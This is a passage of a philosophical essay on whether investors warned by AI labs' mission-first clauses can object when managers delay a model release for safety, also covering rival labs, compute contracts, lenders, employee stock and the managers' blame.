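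A foundation that owns shares also loses money when its decisions hurt the company. That discourages it from harming the company carelessly, but makes caution more expensive. Anthropic's trust has no such stake. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake, close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 28%, but its safety committee must ignore any loss in the value of those shares when it decides whether to halt a release.

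## Does an investor who was warned lose any claim on the company?

Investors who accepted OpenAI's 2023 terms would have had almost no legal case against managers who delayed a release for safety. The company could still have wronged them morally if it broke a promise to them by delaying. Whether it broke one depends on what it told them and what they agreed to.

### Conditions, waivers and warnings

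A promise can include an exception. Jed Lewinsohn's *Limited Assurance* (2021), a philosophy paper on promising, gives the example of someone who promises to keep a friend's secret unless his spouse asks him to account for his whereabouts. If she asks, he can tell her without breaking his promise, because he never promised to keep the secret in that situation.

The same goes for a company that promises investors a share of its profits except where it must give up money to prevent a disaster. In the release-delay case, this company could wait six months, at a cost to investors of $10 billion, without breaking any promise. As long as safety really was its reason for waiting, it would need no excuse and owe no apology. By contrast, someone who misses lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital has an excellent excuse, but she still broke an appointment and should apologize.

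A waiver is different because a person can only waive a right she already has. Seana Shiffrin's *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2007) explains that a patient who consents to an examination gives the doctor permission and also takes on an obligation not to make complaints she could otherwise have made. People can usually withdraw consent, but Shiffrin suggests that consent that binds someone into the future may be a disguised promise not to revoke it. An investor's waiver has to bind her in this way, because it would be useless if she could withdraw it when the company announced a costly delay.

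Anthropic sought something like a waiver when it asked existing shareholders to approve the special share that gives its founders a majority of the general vote, because shareholders who already had votes were giving up influence. People who later bought Class A shares in the public offering had no such influence to give up.

A warning alone does not change an investor's rights. An investor who reads that she may lose all her money can still expect the company to try to succeed, just as a patient warned that an operation may fail still expects the surgeon to finish it. If she has heard only that AI is a risky business, she has accepted that a product may fail, but not that managers may hold back a product that would succeed. OpenAI's notice went further because it combined the warning with a term that put the mission ahead of profit.

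### The case for saying that disclosure is enough

Microsoft is the best example for the view that a warned investor has no complaint. Its lawyers could read OpenAI's terms, which plainly put the mission ahead of profit, and it could have invested its billions elsewhere. The high caps on its returns also compensated it well for the risk. It would be odd to accept that deal and then object when the company did what it had said it might do.

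This argument rests on what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls the "Forfeiture View", that a person who knowingly passes up an outcome can't complain about not having it. In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, he imagines a town that has to move hazardous waste. Its officials build fences, cover the trucks and warn everyone to stay indoors. One woman hears the warnings but sneaks past the guards to watch, and she seems to have only herself to blame when her lungs are damaged.

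Scanlon agrees that she can't complain, but he thinks this is because the officials did enough for her. They gave her a real chance to avoid the danger under good conditions, and took other precautions. He compares her with a man who hears the warning, forgets it and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, yet he can't complain either. In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon describes a gym that is closing and tells members to empty their lockers by 1 April. A member who forgets can fairly lose his tennis racquet, because he had the chance to collect it, even though he never decided to leave it there.

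Microsoft has no complaint under either account, but the two can differ about people in a weaker position. Under the Forfeiture View, all that matters is whether someone knew the terms and went ahead. Scanlon would also consider how good her alternatives were, how much she stood to lose, and what burdens other people would bear if such agreements did not count.

His account works better in some hard cases. For example, a departing OpenAI employee who signed away her legal claims to keep her vested units knew what she was doing, but we can learn little from her signature about whether the terms were fair.

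The risk to other people is a strong reason to hold investors in particular to their agreements. If investors could revive their claims whenever safety became expensive, managers would have to choose between wronging investors and endangering the public. An investor who accepts the limits in advance, with good advice and plenty of other places to put her money, spares managers that choice.

### Growth figures beside the warning

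Companies that warn investors also try to attract them. On the web page for its public offering, Anthropic described itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. It also reported quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. An investor might argue that such promotion cancels the warning.

Lewinsohn's main example suggests that giving someone reasons to expect something usually doesn't amount to promising it. Jacob, a high school student in a country at war, wants to stop his father worrying that he will enlist. He makes no promise, but he gives his reasons for staying at home, including his objections to the war, his painful shins and a new girlfriend. The relationship ends, his views change, and he decides to enlist. His father may be upset, but Jacob has not broken his word. Similarly, a company that gives people reasons to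 expect large profits has not promised to pursue those profits regardless of the consequences.

Lewinsohn uses the example to attack Scanlon's theory of promising, which holds that people can owe us an action because they deliberately assured us they would do it, even if they never used the word "promise". If Scanlon is right, a persuasive sales pitch could create an obligation, but only if the company assured investors that it would put returns first. A 12-fold rise in revenue is evidence of how much money the company could make, but it doesn't assure investors that managers will put returns first when money and safety conflict.

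A sales pitch can still contradict a warning. Suppose managers expect to hold back one model a year for safety reasons, but show investors a forecast in which every model is released on time. Or suppose they tell a large investor in private that the language about the mission is only there to please the staff. Lee (2010), in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces a rule that covers much of this conduct. Roughly, it forbids getting someone to act by leading her to expect something in return that you don't intend to provide, when you can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss.

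Investors don't gain a right to have the model released even if the company misled them. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes on Scanlon, points out that only his principle about promises requires people to do what they led others to expect. His other principles let them correct the mistaken expectation with a warning or compensate for the loss. So a lab that had misled its investors might owe them their money back and still be right to delay the release.

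### Warnings that nobody takes seriously

Some investors may read that safety comes first and assume the company will never act on it. Whether their assumption matters depends partly on whether an agreement can be binding even if no one believes it will be carried out.

On Scanlon's theory, a promise creates an obligation by giving someone an expectation. Shiffrin objects by adapting one of Scanlon's own examples. A man who never repays his debts borrows money and sincerely promises to pay it back. The lender believes he is sincere but doubts he will ever manage it. Surely the man still owes the money because he promised. Southwood and Friedrich also reject the theory in *Promises beyond assurance*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), they think a promise works by inviting trust, whether or not the other person actually trusts. Lewinsohn's *By Convention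 Alone* raises a different problem for several theories of promising, which must explain how a contractual right can pass to a new owner. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, accepts that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, but defends a modified version meant to fix this.

Shiffrin's example is convincing, and similar reasoning applies to an investor who accepted a term that put safety first but privately expected the company never to use it. The investor still accepted the term. Otherwise, people could escape almost any agreement by having a low opinion of the other side.

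Shiffrin distinguishes doubting that someone will keep a promise from doubting that he is serious in making it, as when he is joking. If managers let investors know that they regarded the safety term as a formality, even investors who were warned could reasonably reply that both sides had treated the term as a joke. A lab can make that reply less plausible by giving up some profit for safety early on and telling its investors why.

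### Small investors and index funds

Few investors are as well placed as Microsoft. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its public offering for retail investors (individuals buying for themselves), according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). They reportedly bought about 15% (Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026), or about $12 billion at the offering price.

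Retail investors probably did less to make the price reflect the risk. An analyst at the data company PitchBook called retail money "less sensitive to price" in Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026). But retail investors who bought in the offering paid the same price as professionals, so if the professionals had demanded a discount because of the company's mission, they got it too.

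Many small buyers will not have read the prospectus, but Scanlon thinks people can be responsible for what they should reasonably have understood, even if they didn't read the terms. He imagines clicking "Agree" on a software update without reading it, and says this would not make him responsible for a clause giving Bill Gates half his income for life. Someone buying Anthropic shares should have understood that the price might fall, and that a public benefit corporation might sometimes put other things before profit. But she would have a strong complaint if the company had hidden a right to buy back her shares at half price.

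The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve thinks Scanlon still pays too little attention to the person choosing. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues that we should judge people's opportunities partly by how well placed they are, given their tendencies, to choose well. In Voorhoeve's version of Scanlon's town example, everyone gets the warning, but it makes one person so curious that she visits the site. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe could similarly attract some investors, because they suggest that the company's product is very powerful. A limit on how much of their savings they could invest would protect these investors more than a stronger warning would.

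Savers in index funds may not know that they own a company's shares. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, on 21 December 2026. It qualified under fast-track rules that SpaceX had used earlier in the year (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). Funds that track the index must then buy the shares "whatever they thought of the price" (Parekh, *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, 2026).

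More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, and they are estimated to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic stock (Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026). At that rate, someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $75 of Anthropic. The six-month delay would cost her about 50 cents if the company were worth $1.5 trillion. Parekh reports a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion in purchases, which would roughly double both her stake and her loss.

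Her consent is weak. She chose the fund, or perhaps her employer did, and she could move her money. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 might suit her better, since one of that index's rules could keep Anthropic out for at least 12 months, as Terzo (2026) notes in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*. But a workplace pension plan may offer only a few funds, and most people don't study index rules.

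Anthropic does not need her consent to limits that already existed when her fund bought the shares. Before then, she had no claim on the company's profits and so had nothing to waive. The fund bought shares that already carried those limits, and the seller could not pass on more rights than he had. The same is true of anyone who buys shares on the market later. If she objects to owning them, her complaint is with the people who run the index or chose the fund.

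This argument does not cover limits added after she invested. If Anthropic's founders used their 50.1% of the vote to take away a right that her fund's shares already carried, she would lose something she had, and their votes would not count as her consent.

### What the company still owes

A company that warns its investors must still be honest with them, because the warning only works if they can believe what the company tells them. Stephen Darwall, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that someone who receives a promise can demand that nobody force or trick him into accepting it. An investor who accepts limits on her claims can demand the same.

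Soon after its public offering, Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model. Buyers who knew about the company's mission could hardly object to the delay itself, but they would have had a fair complaint if managers had decided on it before the offering without telling them. Nothing suggests that managers did so.

Investors can expect competence as well. In an example Scanlon discusses, a climber signs a form saying he will not hold a gym liable for injuries, but the form does not cover the gym's negligence. Similarly, investors who let a lab give up money for safety have not agreed to let it waste money. If three months of testing would have reduced the danger as much as six, they can ask why the lab tested for six and gave up another $5 billion.

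Accepting a sacrifice for safety also doesn't mean accepting one for the managers' benefit. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of their own shares in the public offering. The plan was public, and the shares were only about 1% of what they owned. But if founders sold shares while hiding an expensive delay, they would be knowingly passing a loss on to the buyers, and no statement about the mission would justify that.

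A harder problem is that managers can claim to be serving the mission when they are serving themselves. They might blame safety for a delay when the product is simply late, or reject a takeover in the public's name when they mainly want to keep their jobs. A promise with an exception for safety still applies in full when safety is not the real reason. Investors who suspect a false reason will struggle to prove it, because managers control most of the evidence and often have more than one motive.

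An investor who was warned can still ask managers to write down what the danger was, why they expected the delay to reduce it, and who stood to gain. It would help if someone without a financial stake had reviewed the decision. These demands are reasonable even if she agreed to put safety first, because they hold the managers to the terms she accepted.

### People who never agreed to anything

A well-informed investor can therefore release a company from almost any duty to seek a return for her. She could even agree to let it spend everything it earns on safety, but she can't waive claims that belong to others.

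The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that the rights and obligations people create through a promise or other special transaction are limited to the parties. David Owens, another philosopher it discusses, bases the power to consent on what he calls a "permissive interest", which is roughly each person's interest in deciding for herself whether certain acts would wrong her. If an investor could consent on behalf of a stranger, the stranger would lose the control that makes consent worth having.

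A public warning does not give the million people at risk in the release-delay case a way to protect themselves, as the people in Scanlon's town could by staying indoors. A company might reply that it has warned the public too, since anyone can read in Anthropic's prospectus that AI could pose catastrophic risks, but declining to buy the lab's shares would not make those million people any safer.

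An investor has not waived her claim to safety either. She agreed to risk her money, and the company's model would endanger her just as much if she had never invested.

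## Which conflicts does a mission-first clause leave unsettled?

If investors have agreed that the mission comes before their returns, managers who give up profit for the mission wrong nobody. Such an agreement frees the company from at least one dilemma, though perhaps not from every one, by a method familiar in moral philosophy.

### How a ranking removes a conflict

When two moral rules require incompatible actions, one obvious solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to rank the rules and follow the higher one.

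In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a reason for building such solutions into institutions. She argued that dilemmas are real but do not show that a moral code is inconsistent. Greenspan (1983) describes one of the cases, in which a doctor ought to save each of two patients who need him equally but cannot save both. His code is still consistent, because in other circumstances he could obey all of it. Marcus compared this to a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict if a red ace meets a black two, but two players might get through the whole deck without turning up such a pair.

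Marcus concluded that people with some control over their lives and institutions ought to arrange them so that fewer conflicts occur. A mission-primacy clause does this by settling in advance that the mission takes priority over investors' interests. If Marcus is right, a lab that expects the two to conflict and does nothing about it has already neglected a duty.

Alan Donagan's *Consistency in Rationalist Moral Systems* (1984) argues, against Marcus, that a sound moral system never leaves someone who has done no wrong with only wrong options. It allows that people can put themselves in that position by making two conflicting promises, but their fault then lies in having made both. For an AI lab, the earlier fault would be promising investors returns that it could deliver only by betraying its mission, and the lab can avoid this by promising less at the start.

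A little notation shows why the ranking works. Let *a* be the action that would earn investors the most, such as releasing a model today. O(*a*) means that the company ought to do *a*, and O(not-*a*) means that it ought not to. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, does not allow both at once, a point that matters to McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*. Finally, let M mean that the mission forbids *a*. A company that has both aims and no ranking follows two rules:

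- O(*a*)
- If M, then O(not-*a*)

Whenever M is true, these rules contradict each other. "Pursue returns unless the mission forbids it" makes the first rule conditional:

- If not M, then O(*a*)
- If M, then O(not-*a*)

M is either true or false, so only one of the two rules can apply to any decision. Pursuing returns can never require the company to do something its mission forbids.

### When the mission permits what the duty forbids

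The argument covers only those two rules, and the company has another obligation. Let D mean that the duty of non-endangerment forbids *a*. This adds a third rule:

- If D, then O(not-*a*)

| Does the mission forbid *a*? | Does the duty forbid *a*? | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Don't do *a* |
| Yes | No | Don't do *a* |
| No | Yes | Do *a*, and don't do *a* |
| No | No | Do *a* |

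The contradiction also appears in the third row. It can arise because a company's mission concerns the total benefit to humanity, while the duty concerns what the company may do to particular people. A model that speeds up medical research for everyone but puts one city in serious danger might serve the mission and still breach the duty.

The company could avoid the contradiction by weakening the rule about profit to permit, but not require, the pursuit of returns when the mission allows. OpenAI's 2023 notice did roughly this by putting the company "under no obligation" to make a profit. Managers could then obey the duty without breaking any rule, but the clause would not require them to. They could wait or release the model, much like the directors of an ordinary corporation under the business judgment rule.

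OpenAI's present safety rule could be worse than no guidance in such a case, because it requires directors to consider only the mission. If a release would serve the mission on balance but breach the duty, directors who followed the rule literally would have to ignore the duty. They could argue that a mission to benefit humanity already excludes exposing people to unjustified danger. That is probably the best reading, but it adds the duty to the mission. A company could do that explicitly, with a certificate of incorporation that lets directors pursue the mission only in ways that do not expose people to serious risk without justification.

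Directors would still have to decide what counts as a justification. The one that labs offer most often is competition.

### A less careful rival

The release-delay case has so far left out competitors. Suppose a rival is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, ten times the risk of the first lab's model. If the first lab releases immediately, it will win most of the customers. The rival will then do more testing, because it has less to gain from hurrying, and halve its model's risk.

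| Expected deaths | Lab releases now | Lab waits six months |
|---|---|---|
| From the lab's model | 100 | 10 |
| From the rival's model | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 600 | 1,010 |

Releasing now prevents 410 expected deaths and saves investors $10 billion. The mission and profit agree, so a mission-primacy clause has nothing to settle.

Whether the duty of non-endangerment also allows the release depends partly on who is in danger. If both models threaten the same million people, an immediate release lowers each person's chance of dying from about 1 in 990 to about 1 in 1,670. Each of them would therefore have reason to want the release, and it is hard to see what complaint they could have.

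But suppose the lab's model threatens one country and the rival's threatens another. An immediate release then makes people in the first country ten times as likely to die, for the sake of people in the second. Those in the first country could fairly object to bearing a danger because another company is careless. Donagan's moral theory seems to support them, since he held that nobody may do evil so that good may come of it. The lab could answer that imposing a 1-in-10,000 risk is not evil in itself, because people impose small risks on each other whenever they drive. That answer is weaker when the lab could remove most of the risk by waiting.

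The case for release also depends on how the rival reacts. Releasing early adds 90 expected deaths from the lab's own model, so it must cut the rival's risk by more than 9% to be worthwhile. If the rival instead panics and skips tests, raising its risk by 10%, total expected deaths rise to 1,200. Managers have to guess which will happen, with $10 billion at stake for their investors.

In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) distinguishes this kind of ignorance from a genuine dilemma, in which a person does wrong whatever she chooses. The lab may have a good option but not know which one it is, and ranking its aims will not help it find out. It needs better evidence about the rival, and preferably someone without a financial stake to check the estimate. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it let its trustees request outside reviews of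 its risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic).

The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose two labs have models the same as the one in the original case, and each wrongly believes the other is reckless. The expected deaths total 20 if both wait and 200 if both rush to get ahead. The managers of both labs could rush while sincerely putting their missions first.

### Do the mission and profit ever part?

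A mission-first clause affects what a company does only when the mission forbids something profitable. If managers always conclude that making money serves the mission, they can follow the clause perfectly and run the company like any other. They would resemble Marcus's card players, who never have to choose between the rules because the cards they draw never bring the rules into conflict.

Anthropic's founding strategy makes this a serious possibility. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer. Other labs can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they copy practices that help it attract talented staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

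Amodei thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. His argument deserves some weight, because a lab that nobody wanted to work for or buy from could not have set much of an example, and AI development would have continued without Anthropic. But the same argument can justify almost any commercial success as serving the mission.

According to Amodei, Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission, and would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can check a few examples, such as its refusal of the Department of War's terms and its delay in training its next model. So the mission sometimes costs the company money in the short run.

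Anthropic may soon face a more expensive test. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic filed its prospectus six weeks later. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a November amendment added that Anthropic might "imminently" reach its own policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

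A business plan of this kind is compatible with "very carefully" but much harder to reconcile with "if at all." If Anthropic concluded that the process was too dangerous to continue, it would have to abandon what it had told investors it needed in order to compete.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the clearest promise by any lab to give up commercial success. It committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

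Keeping this promise could cost stockholders almost all the value of their shares. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that stake was about 22.3%, as the group has estimated, the whole company was worth about $900 billion. It would presumably be worth far less if it stopped competing and helped someone else instead.

The promise appears to have survived OpenAI's restructuring, since the agreements with the attorneys general require the company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this and to describe any preparations. OpenAI has wide discretion to decide that the promise does not yet apply. It could deny that a rival is close to AGI, or accept that it is close but deny that it is careful enough to deserve help.

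OpenAI could also fairly argue that circumstances have changed. If only two projects are close to AGI, one can end the race by joining the other, but with half a dozen, the rest would keep racing and might take the departing company's customers. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it removed its profit caps.

This might justify replacing the promise with one better suited to a crowded field, such as a commitment to join any pause that most leading labs accept, but not letting it lapse quietly. OpenAI had named in advance a situation in which it would give up its business, which gave outsiders a way to tell whether it meant what it said about the mission.

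### Slowing down together

Anthropic now prefers promises that depend on what other companies do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Amodei's September plan follows the same pattern. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second step needs AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei notes that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law. The third step needs agreements with authoritarian governments.

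In the example of the two labs that mistrust each other, an agreement to wait would cut expected deaths from 200 to 20, which neither lab could achieve alone. It would also cost investors less than if only one lab waited, because neither lab would lose customers to the other. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

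A mission-primacy clause matters when a delay would make the company fall behind. A company does not need the clause to accept a delay that preserves its competitive position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the call to slow down came from Anthropic, which was then leading the race. A slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order would suit the leader. But Karpf also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, so at least two of the companies trailing Anthropic did not see the proposal as a trick.

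It is harder to say what a lab should do until the others agree to slow down. A driver who thinks everyone should slow down near a school still has to slow down herself, and the same could be said of a lab. Anthropic would say that this comparison misses the danger that a less careful lab may overtake it if it slows down. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that from society's perspective "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

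That is a reasonable way to judge a mission, but as the example of the two countries shows, it does not fully answer the people whom Anthropic's model would endanger. The argument also depends on other companies responding to a pause by making the world more dangerous. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. Until it does arise, the argument better supports making plans than releasing a dangerous model.

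Anthropic recently delayed training without waiting for others to do so. How long it could sustain a delay depends partly on its contracts.

### Suppliers and lenders

Cloud companies, chip lessors and lenders have separate contracts with a lab, which a mission-primacy clause does not override.

On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed that it owes $895.4 billion under such contracts, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that its first prospectus had left the total blank, so readers had to add up the pieces themselves. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion in late October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion after including deals to lease chips.

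The total rose again eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion was due in the year after September 2026 and that Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum it must pay Microsoft at $44.9 billion, Amazon at $110.0 billion and Google at $121.3 billion. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

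These contracts would not prevent a six-month delay. Anthropic would owe its suppliers about $35 billion over that time, close to six months of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would keep selling its existing models and could use idle computers for safety tests. After its public offering, it had enough cash to pay these bills several times over.

Stopping for several years would be much harder. Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Kahn explains that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that as of June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If rivals released better models while it waited, its revenue could shrink as its bills grew.

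Suppose that in the third year of such a stop, Anthropic's managers feared they could not pay Google. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would have a claim on its assets before stockholders did. The managers might then release a model they considered too dangerous and tell themselves that the mission required the company to survive.

Amodei has tried to leave Anthropic some financial slack. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand was weak. He also said that buying too little computing could send customers to competitors. Some of the slack that protects the company against weak demand could also cover the cost of acting cautiously.

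Marcus's advice to arrange institutions to make conflicts rarer applies to these contracts as much as to a certificate of incorporation. A lab could negotiate the right to postpone deliveries or resell capacity during a safety pause. Suppliers would charge for this, and a lab's willingness to pay would show how seriously it took the possibility of stopping.

Some suppliers also own shares. In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $135 billion to $160 billion, and put Google's stake at about 14%. With a 14% stake, Google would lose about $1.4 billion in the release-delay case. But Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing power, and Google's own AI models might gain customers in the meantime. So Google might not want a quick release, though it would want Anthropic to stay solvent.

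Lenders may have simpler interests. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit line that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity and closes 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or about May 2029. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment had no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

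In an arrangement like that, lenders depend largely on Anthropic's lease payments. They do not share in its profits if a model succeeds, so they have less reason than stockholders to want a risky release, but they do have reason to object to a long pause that might leave the rent unpaid. A loan agreement can also require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash and let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower falls below it. A lab that accepted such a term would limit how long it could wait, whatever its stockholders had agreed to.

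### Staff who own stock

Employees with stock can pressure a lab by threatening to leave, as OpenAI employees did in 2023. They can also affect a decision earlier and less visibly, because they test the models and write the estimates that directors rely on.

In the release-delay case, directors who ignored the $10 billion would still rely on someone's estimate that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000. If the person who made that estimate held $5 million in company stock, she would have a reason to hope it was low. Even if she were honest, she might stop testing a little sooner after a reassuring result, or ask for one more check after an alarming one. A rule about what directors may consider does not govern these choices.

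Many employees of safety-minded labs took their jobs because they worry about AI, and some would resign if they thought a release was reckless. Some also plan to give their money away. Rijo reports that Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of charges in the third quarter for a donation-matching programme. Planning to donate does not entirely remove the conflict, since an employee who intends to sell her stock to buy malaria nets has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

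Outside evaluators can help here if they own no stock in the company they examine. They would still depend on employees to tell them where to look, but they could repeat the tests behind an estimate and ask why the testing stopped when it did.

### Does writing the clause lessen blame?

Suppose the lab releases its model immediately and the disaster happens. Relatives of the dead ask whether the mission-primacy clause makes the lab's managers more or less to blame.

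The managers could say the clause shows that they cared. They saw that investors' money might push them towards danger, and they gave up some freedom to raise money on ordinary terms so that they could resist that pressure. Marcus recommended this kind of precaution.

The relatives could reply that the clause proves the managers saw the conflict coming. Companies worry about this kind of reply. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti complains that the prospectus treats harm to the public mainly as a possible cost to the company, and proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

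If a lab's leaders have written essays about the danger, a mission-first clause adds little evidence that they foresaw it. A lab that kept quiet could still be to blame, because people can be responsible for risks they should have noticed but didn't. If writing a clause counted as a confession, lawyers would advise companies not to write one. American courts generally do not let an injured person prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the hazard after the accident, partly because of a similar concern that this would discourage repairs.

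The clause does take away an excuse. Managers of an ordinary company might sincerely, even if mistakenly, believe they owe it to stockholders to release the model. Managers with a mission-primacy clause cannot say this, because their investors agreed that they could wait. If they release the model for the money, they are more to blame than they would be without the clause.

The managers might say instead that they faced a dilemma. In Sayre-McCord's sense of the word, they would be admitting wrongdoing. If they only mean that the choice was difficult, the relatives can ask how hard the managers tried to find the right answer.

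Donagan would ask what the lab did earlier that left it with only bad options. The lab may have been wrong to promise suppliers more than it could pay if it had to stop, or to train a model before anyone knew how to test it. Accepting investors' money on clear terms may not have been wrong.

Marcus thought that even someone who makes the best choice available in a dilemma can have reason to feel guilty about the duty she failed to meet, and that this guilt is useful because it moves her to prevent future dilemmas. Similarly, a lab that nearly released a dangerous model because it could not pay for its computers would have a reason to renegotiate its computing contracts before training another model.
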